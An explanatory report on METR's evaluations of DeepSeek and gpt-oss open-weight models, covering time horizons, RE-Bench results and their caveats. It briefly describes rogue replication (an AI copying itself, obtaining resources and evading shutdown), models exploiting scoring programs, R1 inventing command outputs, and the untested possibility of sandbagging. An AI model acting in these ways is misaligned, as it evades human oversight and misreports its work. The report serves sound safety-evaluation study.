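# METR's evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and gpt-oss models for autonomy and AI research ability

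## What METR measures and what it calls an autonomy risk

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests how much advanced AI systems can do on their own. It works mostly with language models, the technology behind chatbots, and tests them as agents. A program gives the model access to a computer's command line, and the model types commands and reads the output until it submits a result. METR's list of its evaluations, *Evaluation reports*, runs from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Most entries carry the label "Partnership", which means METR worked with the developer. METR accepts no compensation for any of this work.

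Three entries from 2025 are marked "No company involvement" instead. They cover DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, all from Chinese developers. METR didn't need permission for these tests because the models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can then run, copy and retrain the model. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it collects its measurements, also lists two open-weight models from later that year, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. OpenAI involved METR in its risk assessment of gpt-oss-120b, and METR (2025) mentions in a progress report that it released a summary of its input.

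A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor it for misuse, tighten its filters or shut it down. It can do none of this for copies that other people have downloaded. A test of an open-weight model therefore has to cover every later copy, including modified ones.

### The two dangers

One danger that motivates METR's autonomy tests is AI research automation, in which AI systems do enough of the work of AI development to speed it up greatly. Each generation of systems could then help build a better one, until progress outruns the safety measures prepared for it. In 2025 this was mostly a forecast, but METR has since tried to measure it inside a company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent eleven weeks investigating research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and reported in November 2026 that the company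 had made roughly two years of progress in one year. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, though human researchers still directed the work and used the models largely as assistants. The models were Anthropic's own and unreleased, so the finding does not carry over to models the public can download.

The other danger is rogue replication, in which an AI system copies itself, obtains resources and keeps running outside human control. METR's early 2025 reports call this autonomous replication and adaptation. Such a system would need money or computing power, a server to run on, a working copy of itself, and a way around people's efforts to stop it. If the model is closed, someone or the model itself must first obtain the weights, a step that is unnecessary for an open-weight model because its weights are publicly available to download.

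METR mostly tests for these two threats indirectly, rather than having a model attempt the whole dangerous activity. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (March 2025) describes tasks in cyberattack, AI research, general software engineering and the skills needed for replication. METR includes ordinary engineering work because it expects a model's general ability to plan, use tools and recover from errors to limit how well it can do the dangerous activities too. If so, a broad measure of autonomy is evidence about both threats, and the one METR uses is the time horizon.

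### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to compare models of very different ability on one scale. The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person about a second. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another about an hour, and speeding up a stock-trading simulator with custom GPU code about eight hours. Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST, and a handful from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. A program scores every task.

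METR measures how long a task takes by paying people, called "baseliners", to do it. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. For the DeepSeek-R1 evaluation, they logged in to the same kind of machine that the model used. Unlike the model, they could look things up on the web, but they could not use AI tools. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, METR's staff estimate the time. Kwa and colleagues had human times for 148 tasks and estimates for 21.

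The human times depend heavily on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The human times in the suite therefore describe a competent newcomer, such as a freelancer in the first week, and are far too long for an expert who already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues also left failed attempts out of the human times, partly because their pay scheme rewarded contractors for giving up early and moving on, so many failures had little to do with difficulty. They conceded that this probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with failed attempts included and got horizons 28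 to 47 percent higher, but the doubling time barely changed.

Then the model takes the same tasks. METR first chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop, and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. This is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. METR then does about six independent runs on each task in a separate test set (Kwa and colleagues used eight), with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Each run is a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass threshold that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring program to gain points, and re-score them.

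What remains is to turn some hundreds of passes and fails into one number. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a given task, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b is the slope, a measure of how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the two logarithms cancel, the exponential equals 1, and p is one half, which is why h is the horizon. The logarithm means that the curve treats a step from ten minutes to twenty as equal to a step from five hours to ten. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of task length multiplies the model's odds of success by exp(−b). (Another base would only rescale b.)

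A hypothetical model with h of 60 minutes and b of 0.6 has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task. Each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by 0.55, so its chance falls to about 35% at two hours and 23% at four. At half an hour, its chance is about 65%. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% time horizon of h × 2^(−1.39/b), or about 12 minutes. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

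METR fits h and b separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Because some tasks are near-copies of one another, METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so sixteen variations on one puzzle count as four tasks.

The formula assumes that a task's difficulty for a machine rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. They found almost no rise in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. By their account, moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters for the DeepSeek models of early 2025 because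 METR put R1's horizon at about 35 minutes, just past the range where they found difficulty barely rises.

### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, though people often read it as the time a model can work unattended. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than that. A January note on the limits of the measure, by one of the original paper's lead authors, describes the horizon as the amount of consecutive human labour that a model can replace at a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). Doing many short tasks doesn't give a model a long horizon. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

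A model with a two-hour time horizon has about an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its odds vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wanted to hand such work to GPT-5 would need to know which third a task fell into, or have an easy way to check the result.

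The horizon describes one kind of work, since the suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. When METR applied the method to other domains, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. So an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do every eight-hour job. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks even within their own suite.

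These restrictions mean that the suite covers the two dangers unevenly. Its software and machine-learning tasks are close to AI research, or at least to its engineering side. They are further from rogue replication, which involves some plain system administration but also activities that no task in the suite resembles, such as earning money or dealing with suspicious people.

### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

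In January 2026 METR replaced its March 2025 task suite, which it now calls Time Horizon 1.0, with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR reported adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, mostly where a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors or a model could easily cheat. It also moved the tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

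| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Software | Vivaria | Inspect |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version), 50% horizon | 5.4 min | 3.5 min |
| o3, 50% horizon | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5, 50% horizon | 138 min | 214 min |
| Doubling time of the horizon since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

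The switch raised GPT-5's result by 55 percent, though the model itself had not changed. METR attributes most of these shifts to the different tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the new software. It tested the DeepSeek, gpt-oss and Kimi models between February and November 2025, before the larger suite existed, and the R1 report used a still earlier set of 76 tasks. Comparing one of those results with a 1.1 figure for a closed model would overstate or understate the gap between them.

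METR made a further correction on 3 March 2026. Its fitting program had included a regularization term, a penalty on the square of the slope b, which made every curve flatter than the data warranted. The R1 report lists this penalty among the settings of the analysis. A strong model passes most of the suite, so the data determine the upper part of its curve, and a flatter curve from there falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore overstated the 50% horizons of strong models and understated those of weak ones. METR (2026) reports in a note on modelling assumptions that the fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Models in the middle of the range changed less, probably including DeepSeek-R1, which was far above GPT-4 and far below the strongest models of 2026. The 80% horizons had been too low for nearly every model.

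By February 2026, METR (2026) described even the enlarged 1.1 suite in a progress report as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost everything in it. Since May, the tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful.

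### RE-Bench

The time horizon mixes AI research with everything else. For AI research alone METR uses RE-Bench, which originally consisted of seven machine-learning engineering problems, each meant to occupy a human expert for about eight hours. An agent might get a script that trains a language model and have to make it run faster without changing what it does, or write graphics-processor code for a very large calculation. It might get a language model whose table of word representations somebody has scrambled, and have to recover as much of its performance as possible. In the other tasks the agent

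- builds a text predictor from a restricted set of components, without division or exponentiation;
- uses small experiments to predict the best settings for a training run more than fifty times larger;
- turns GPT-2, an old and small model, into a usable chatbot;
- writes prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems.

None of these tasks has a single right answer. The agent tries something, measures the result, and tries to improve on it, much as an engineer at an AI company routinely does.

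To compare models with people on RE-Bench, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, whom it found through its staff's professional contacts, among applicants for a research job at METR and among graduate students. It asked them for a decent score after two hours and the best score they could reach after eight. Unlike the baseliners for the other tasks, they could use AI assistants. Each task starts from a working but mediocre solution, which scores 0. A reference solution, on which an expert spent much longer than eight hours, scores 1. The human average after eight hours was 0.64. A model's RE-Bench score therefore reflects how good its work was, while the time horizon is based only on whether it passed each task.

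The time horizon includes the same tasks, counted as eight-hour tasks. To pass one, a model must reach the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. Only five of these tasks remain in Time Horizon 1.1.

When METR uses RE-Bench on its own, it gives models a time budget and fills it by running the model k times and keeping the best result (best-of-k). Each DeepSeek-R1 run lasted 30 minutes, so the one-hour score was the better of two runs and the two-hour score the best of four. By the same rule, a sixteen-hour score is the best of 32. METR left out the small-experiments task here, leaving six tasks, because a model can do well on it with a lucky guess, which becomes more likely over 32 attempts. METR extended the human data in the same way, using the better of two experts' eight-hour results to represent sixteen hours of work and the best of four to represent thirty-two.

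Best-of-k is an odd way to model a long working day, because a person who continues from hour eight to hour sixteen builds on their earlier work instead of starting afresh. METR acknowledges that the extrapolated human scores may be off for this reason. For the models, best-of-k removes the need to keep a long project on course, which agents of early 2025 were bad at. METR found that R1 recovered poorly from its own mistakes and thought that it might do better by starting over. The budgets also run on clock time, so a model on a slow server gets less done. METR reaches open-weight models through whatever company hosts them, so part of their score can depend on the host.

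### Why the tasks are easier than the danger

METR designs all of its autonomy tasks to be easier than the activities it worries about. Finding a flaw in a small test website, for example, is much easier than running a criminal hacking operation, and speeding up one training script is much easier than running a research programme. METR therefore treats failure on these tasks as a good sign that a model lacks the dangerous ability, but doing as well as people on them does not show that a model is dangerous.

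Kwa and colleagues list several ways in which their tasks differ from real work, and these support the claim that the tasks are easier: a program can score every result, no other agents compete or interfere, resources are seldom scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. An AI system trying to survive on rented servers while people tried to shut it down would have none of these advantages. The 50% success rate is also lenient. METR notes that AI research may require high reliability, and at an 80% success rate none of the models in its R1 comparison could handle tasks longer than 20 minutes.

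The inference holds only if the dangerous activity depends on the skills that the tasks test, though, and if the model failed because it lacked the ability. On the first condition, METR is betting that general autonomy is the bottleneck. That is a reasonable bet for AI research, where engineering is a large part of the job, but a less certain one for replication, where a system with a narrow talent for spreading might not need to write good software. On the second, METR gave R1 at most 8 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and ten hours per task, with a scaffold that it had tuned for less than a week, and it acknowledges that more work on elicitation could have raised the score. METR also did not check whether the model was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

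METR's tasks offer reassurance only while models keep failing them. Once models pass nearly all of them, METR has to turn to harder tasks or other evidence, as it did at Anthropic. The open-weight models of 2025 had not reached that point, so their failures were still informative.

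## DeepSeek-V3, R1 and R1-0528

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes the weights of its main models. It released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose chat model, on 26 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a chain of thought, often a very long one, before answering. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what reasoning adds. On 28 May 2025 DeepSeek released an improved version, R1-0528.

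METR published its findings on V3 on 12 February 2025 and on R1 on 5 March, according to the list of past evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In the R1 report, METR found R1 only marginally better than V3, and found no significant evidence that R1 could act more autonomously than existing models. The small gap surprised METR, because R1 had scored far higher than V3 on programming problems in DeepSeek's own tests.

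### How METR set up R1 as an agent

METR ran R1 through Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models on its own servers, instead of DeepSeek's own service, to keep its tasks out of DeepSeek's training data. A model trained on the tasks might pass them from memory, which is also why METR keeps most of its task families private. Fireworks' speed varied during the tests but was comparable to DeepSeek's.

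The general autonomy test had 76 tasks. Seven were the RE-Bench problems, and the other 69 came from 27 families, each with its own set-up and scoring method. For example, a web-hacking family might have one task about injecting database commands through a web form and another about planting a script in a page that other visitors open. The tasks take people between 5 minutes and 8 hours, though few take more than 4 hours.

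METR's baseliners lacked the expertise for 18 of the tasks, so METR estimated the human time by examining each task. These 18 apparently include the RE-Bench problems. METR had human attempts at those, but had collected them so differently that it thought estimates would be more comparable with the other times. The human times for the longest tasks therefore rest largely on judgement. This matters less for R1 than for a stronger model, because R1's success rate drops to 50% on much shorter tasks. The measured times are also rough, since METR had only a few attempts per task and some people took far longer than others.

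METR used a version of the Triframe scaffold, which takes the model through three stages for each command. The model first writes a plan. It then proposes six commands, three using the plan and three without it, so that a bad plan doesn't affect every option. Finally, it rates each proposal twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average rating.

Suppose the agent has to find out why a program crashes, and its plan is to read the error log. Three of the six proposals might open the log in different ways, and the others might be to rerun the program, to list the files, and to search the code for a suspicious function. If rerunning the program got ratings of 2 and 1, and no other proposal averaged more than 1, the scaffold would rerun the program. The model would then see the output and write a new plan. Each command takes one plan, six proposals and twelve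 ratings.

R1 had no built-in format for calling tools at the time, so METR told it to put each command in a marked-off block of code. If R1 wrote several blocks, the scaffold ran the first and discarded everything after it. METR also removed R1's chain of thought from the history before each new step, because it took up so much room. These changes raised R1's performance on the practice tasks.

The removal probably had a drawback too, because R1 could not use what it had worked out in its chain of thought at earlier steps, except for anything it had included in the visible plan or command.

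METR spent less than a week on this work, which it called "moderate elicitation", but R1's results on the practice tasks still improved noticeably. The practice tasks were few, drawn from seven families, and METR generally ran R1 only on the most informative ones. It also used them to check the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7, but METR used 1 because a comparison with 0.6 had shown no statistically significant difference.

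Each run was limited to ten hours and 8 million tokens. The token limit was tight for R1 because its chains of thought rambled, went back over earlier steps and repeated work. R1 could not shorten them, even when the prompt warned that the budget was nearly gone. METR thinks a larger token budget might have raised R1's score.

Excluding some runs probably also made the score too high. METR left out about 3% of runs because the host's connection was unstable and they ran over time, and it ignored runs that failed because of server errors. The agent likely caused some of those errors itself, so ignoring the failed runs removes some of its careless ones.

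### A horizon of about 35 minutes

From these runs METR calculated a 50% time horizon of slightly over 35 minutes for R1 and slightly under 33 minutes for V3, a difference of about 6 percent. With the slope of 0.6 from the worked example in the previous section, R1 would have a 51% chance of completing a task on which V3 had a 50% chance. METR also ran R1 on a slightly larger set of tasks than the other models, and had seen an even smaller gap on a different set. The March results therefore can't show that R1 was the better agent.

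Compared with closed models, R1 performed slightly better than o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. It performed much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the version Anthropic released in October 2024. METR concluded that R1 was roughly level with the best models of September 2024.

These comparisons involve some extra noise because METR used different scaffolds for some of the models, choosing whichever worked better for each, and corrected scoring programs and clarified instructions between evaluations. It expected the corrections to matter little, because scores had not changed significantly when it re-ran earlier models on improved tasks.

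Overall, METR found no strong evidence that R1 could carry out cyberattacks, replicate itself, or do general autonomous work better than a human expert who spent more than half an hour on it. Even if METR's estimate of R1's time horizon were much too low, R1 would still fall far short of doing work that takes a person several days.

### R1 on AI research tasks

For the six RE-Bench problems, METR replaced Triframe with AIDE, a scaffold built for machine-learning competitions, because AIDE did better in early trials. AIDE has a model write a complete program, runs it, and uses the results to decide whether to repair that program or build on the best one so far. A second model reads the output and provides feedback. METR used V3 for this because reading a results log takes little reasoning and R1 was slow. A similar pairing of GPT-4o and o1 had the best results on MLE-bench, OpenAI's benchmark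 of machine-learning competitions.

METR did less tuning here than on the general tasks because it had no spare research problems to practise on, and it had found that lessons from the general practice tasks did not carry over well. It chose 30-minute runs after a little experimentation and a look at how other models did at different run lengths.

Given sixteen hours per task, R1 performed at about the 28th percentile of human experts. Its score improved with more time, but not as quickly as those of the best closed models, and it needed sixteen hours to match what o1 achieved in one.

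Under METR's best-of-k rule, the sixteen-hour figure should be the best of 32 half-hour runs, but METR says only that it ran R1 at least seven times on each task. It may have reached 32 by resampling from a smaller pool of runs. If so, the figure probably understates what 32 separate attempts would have achieved, because resampling can't produce a result better than the best run in the pool.

METR is inconsistent about how R1 compared with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without a reasoning stage, released in May 2024. In its summary it puts R1 level with GPT-4o and V3, but in its results section it puts R1 below GPT-4o, Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Both statements could be loose descriptions of a small gap, or they could refer to different time budgets.

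Either way, R1 did no better than GPT-4o, a much older model that answers without a long chain of thought. R1's general time horizon is far longer than GPT-4o's, but its advantage on short tasks did not carry over to the long machine-learning problems, which are the closest thing in METR's tests to AI research.

METR concluded that slowness did not explain R1's poor result on RE-Bench, although runs are time-limited and R1 takes a long time to write its chains of thought. It found that R1 divided its time between generating text and running commands much as other models did. This does not fully rule out slowness, because two agents can divide half an hour in the same way and still get through different numbers of attempts. METR also looked briefly through some of the runs for cheating, such as storing an answer in advance to make code look faster, and noticed none.

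METR concluded that R1's ability to do AI research by itself was "likely insufficient" to significantly speed up algorithmic progress. It also expected agents with a larger total time budget to score meaningfully higher. METR did not test how much R1 could help a human researcher.

### Why reasoning added so little

In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, both of which consist of programming puzzles. METR points out that the gains were much smaller on SWE-bench Verified (7 points), where a model has to fix real bugs in existing software, and on Aider Polyglot (3 points), which tests code editing in several programming languages.

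The largest gains came on problems that a model can solve in a single answer. METR deliberately chose tasks that need more than that, which is probably much of the explanation. R1 was good at single answers, and when it understood a question, it could sometimes write a medium-length program that worked the first time.

Reasoning does help some agents, however. The gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview on the same tasks was much larger than the gap between V3 and R1, so something specific to R1 seems to have held it back. METR describes several recurring faults in the runs it inspected.

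R1 sometimes wrote a command in its chain of thought and then made up the output without running the command. An agent that does this might, for instance, conclude from that output that a test had passed and submit code that doesn't work.

R1 also followed instructions unreliably. METR asked for exactly one command at a time, and R1 occasionally gave none or several. Sometimes it skipped the chain of thought, or called a tool partway through it and stopped writing. In other outputs the marker that ends the chain of thought appeared more than once, and METR ignored those outputs during elicitation because it could not easily tell where the answer began. Such faults can waste a step when a program has to extract a command from the text.

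R1's poor recovery from its own mistakes is probably the fault that hurts it most on long tasks. It would try several times to fix its code and fail, or persist with an approach that was not working. An agent may make few mistakes on a short task, but hardly anyone programs for several hours without making an error. An agent that cannot recover will therefore do much worse as tasks get longer, even if it solves puzzles well.

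METR published a few transcripts of R1's runs and warned that they were not typical, because it had picked them to show varied and substantial behaviour. Many other runs showed hardly any activity or progress. Those runs are weaker evidence of the limits of R1's skill than serious failed attempts would be.

METR speculated that basic post-training for agency could significantly increase R1's abilities as an agent. Post-training teaches a model to behave in particular ways after it has learned from large amounts of text. Here it would mean practice in using tools over many steps. The idea is plausible for R1's formatting errors, because a model can learn to give one command and wait for the real output, and a week's work on the scaffold had already helped.

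It is less obvious that such training would help R1 recover from mistakes, which may depend on deeper abilities. METR did not do this training, so its report does not measure how much it would help. But R1's weights are public, and anyone with enough computing power could try.

### Why later figures for the same models differ

METR's later figures for these models come from Time Horizon 1.0. According to its update log, METR added R1 to its tracker on 6 March 2025 and V3 on 27 June, the day it published a report on DeepSeek and Qwen models. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's Time Horizon 1.0 data, lists four DeepSeek models, including a version of V3 that DeepSeek released in March 2025.

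| Model | Released | 50% horizon in the R1 report | 50% horizon on Time Horizon 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | no figure in the text | 9.2 min |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | slightly below R1 | 22.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | October 2024 | well above R1 | 29.6 min |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | just under 33 min | 18.5 min |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | just over 35 min | 26.9 min |
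| DeepSeek-V3, March version | March 2025 | not tested | 23.3 min |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | not tested | 32.2 min |

The page is a second-hand copy, but it seems accurate. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it published its own 1.0 figures for a dozen closed models, and the copy matches them, allowing for rounding.

V3's horizon fell by 44 percent between the two measurements and R1's by 23 percent, although DeepSeek's published weights were the same. The most likely cause is the change of tasks. The R1 report used 76 tasks, none shorter than about 5 minutes, while Time Horizon 1.0 uses 170, including many that take a person seconds. METR had warned in the R1 report that its result was sensitive to the choice of tasks. The later switch to Time Horizon 1.1 also shifted the figures for closed models, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent.

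The uncertainty in a single horizon is also large. On Time Horizon 1.0, METR gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 56 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 28 to 94. An interval of the same proportions around R1's 26.9 minutes would run from about 13 to 45, which includes the 35 minutes that METR first reported. For V3, the interval would be about 9 to 31 minutes, which just excludes the 33 that METR first reported.

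These intervals describe how far a horizon might move if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks. They are suitable for judging the change between two suites, but they exaggerate the uncertainty about which of two models is better on the same tasks.

On Time Horizon 1.0, a later suite, R1's horizon is 45 percent longer than V3's, compared with 6 percent in the R1 report. Reasoning therefore probably helped more than METR first thought, though still less than in OpenAI's models, where o1-preview's horizon is 2.4 times GPT-4o's. The gap between R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) also shrank. METR had called R1 "much worse", but on the later suite its horizon is less than 3 minutes shorter.

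The later versions also give some evidence on METR's speculation about post-training. The March version of V3, which has no reasoning stage, reached 23.3 minutes, closing more than half the gap to R1. R1-0528 reached 32.2 minutes, a fifth more than the original R1. DeepSeek evidently improved these models within a few months, so METR's figures from March were not the limit of what the models could do. But the gains were modest, and an update may change many things at once, so these results don't show what training aimed specifically at long tasks would have achieved.

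R1-0528 made no visible progress on reliability. Its 80% horizon on Time Horizon 1.0 is about 4 minutes, the same as V3's, even though its 50% horizon is nearly twice as long. (Both figures predate METR's correction of its fitting program, so the true values are probably somewhat higher.) R1-0528 could do longer tasks than V3 half of the time but still failed too many short ones. Faults like R1's invented outputs and missing commands would produce this pattern, because they can ruin a five-minute task as easily as a long one, but nobody has published a breakdown of R1-0528's failures that would confirm this.

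None of these figures comes from Time Horizon 1.1. At least one online aggregator gives R1 a horizon of about 27 minutes on that suite, but this is almost certainly the 1.0 figure of 26.9 minutes, mislabeled. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new suite and published no DeepSeek figure among them. A forum user, louismegatron, who worked with both sets of data, found no Chinese model in the newer one.

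METR gives several reasons for leaving models out. The one that best fits DeepSeek is that a model was well behind the leaders at release and so unlikely to change the trend. R1 would probably have scored lower on the new suite, since closed models of similar strength did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) fell from about 30 minutes to 20, and o1-preview from 22 to 19.

### What the lower price adds

In the R1 report, METR also found that the best open-weight models were 5 to 28 times cheaper than closed models that had performed as well about seven months earlier, depending on which company hosted them. The report doesn't show the calculation, but because the range depends on the host, the comparison probably uses prices per token.

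The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and R1 uses a lot. If R1 cost a fifth as much per token as the closed model and wrote three times as much text, a task would cost three-fifths as much. At the other end of the range, R1 could write ten times as much text and a task would still cost little more than a third as much.

A low price also lets a user run a model again when it fails. METR noted in the R1 report that simple methods that spend a great deal of computing on a task had produced surprisingly strong results in its other work, and that some of its tasks might be close to saturation for agents that work this way. louismegatron argues that Chinese open-weight models can match the leading Western ones on METR's 1.0 tasks if they simply run twice, and that they remain cheaper. The comparisons include R1-0528 against o3, which OpenAI had released six weeks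 before it. If a model has probability p of completing a task and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

r = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 50% chance of success per attempt has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. To have a 50% chance over two attempts, it needs only about a 29% chance on each. With a slope of 0.6, a model has a 29% chance on tasks about 2.8 times as long as its 50% horizon. Allowing two attempts would therefore raise R1-0528's horizon from 32 minutes to roughly 90, close to o3's 94.

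This calculation overestimates how much a second attempt helps, because the fitted curve averages over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it never completes. A second attempt helps only with tasks that the model sometimes completes, which for GPT-5 were about a third of the tasks near its horizon. louismegatron's formula avoids the averaging by treating each task separately, but more attempts still don't help on tasks where p, the chance of success, is zero.

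The successful attempt also has to be identified. A program does this in METR's tests, and an intruder can often tell at once whether a cyberattack has worked. In AI research, checking a result may take longer than producing it. The closed model can also be run twice, although its owner's customers pay more for each attempt.

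## gpt-oss-120b: the time-horizon measurement and the autonomy judgment

METR had speculated that R1 might become a much better agent if someone trained it to use tools over many steps. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b to use tools when it released the model on 5 August 2025. It released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the weights, even commercially.

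According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only about 5.1 billion of them to process each token. Most of the parameters belong to sub-networks called experts. Each of the model's 36 layers has 128 experts, and the model uses four of them for each token. OpenAI stores most of the weights at just over four bits each, so the model fits on a single graphics card with 80 GB of memory. DeepSeek-R1 is several times larger and needs a server with several such cards. The smaller size makes one step of rogue replication easier, because a copy of gpt-oss-120b trying to keep itself running would have to find only one card.

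OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning, using methods similar to those behind its closed model o3. Through this training, the model learned to search the web, run Python code and call other programs in the middle of its chain of thought. R1 lacked a built-in format for such calls.

### The 45-minute horizon

METR estimated that gpt-oss-120b had a 50% time horizon of about 45 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 7 minutes on Time Horizon 1.0. These were the longest horizons METR had found for an open-weight model up to then. R1-0528, released ten weeks earlier, had reached 32 minutes and 4 minutes on the same tasks. The gain in the 80% horizon is more interesting, since R1-0528 had not improved on V3 there. The figures are still rough, and if the uncertainty is proportionally the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon could be anywhere from about 22 to 76 minutes.

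METR's update log dates the result to 6 August 2025, the day after the model's release. METR also says that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so either it had early access to the model or the date in the log is too early. The second seems more likely, because METR didn't list gpt-oss-120b among its evaluations in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) but did in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025).

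The score also depends on how the host sets the model up. METR looks for a host that runs an open-weight model correctly and keeps no data. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on its own message format, harmony, and warns that the model performs at its best only when the software around it follows that format, for example by deleting the chains of thought from earlier turns of a conversation. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a post by the blogger thezvi, mentions reports that many people were configuring the model wrongly. Such a mistake by METR's host would have made the measured horizon too short, though METR has reported no sign of one.

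Users can also set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, rises from 47.9% at low effort to 62.4% at high. METR doesn't say in its log entry which setting it used.

### What the horizon implies for longer tasks

The two horizons are enough to recover the whole of METR's fitted curve. Putting 45 and 7 minutes into the formula for the 80% horizon, h × 2^(−1.39/b), gives

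2^(1.39/b) = 45/7 ≈ 6.4

The base-2 logarithm of 6.4 is about 2.68, so the slope b is 1.39 divided by 2.68, or about 0.52. A two-hour task is 120/45, or about 2.7 times, as long as the 50% horizon, which is 1.42 doublings. Multiplying by b gives 0.73, and the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(0.73)), or about 33%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Time the task takes a human | Predicted success of gpt-oss-120b |
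|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 84% |
| 15 minutes | 69% |
| 45 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 22% |
| 8 hours | 15% |

The evidence for the bottom rows of the table is much weaker than for the top ones. The bottom rows include the 15% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled engineer a full day, which may look high for a model that runs on one graphics card.

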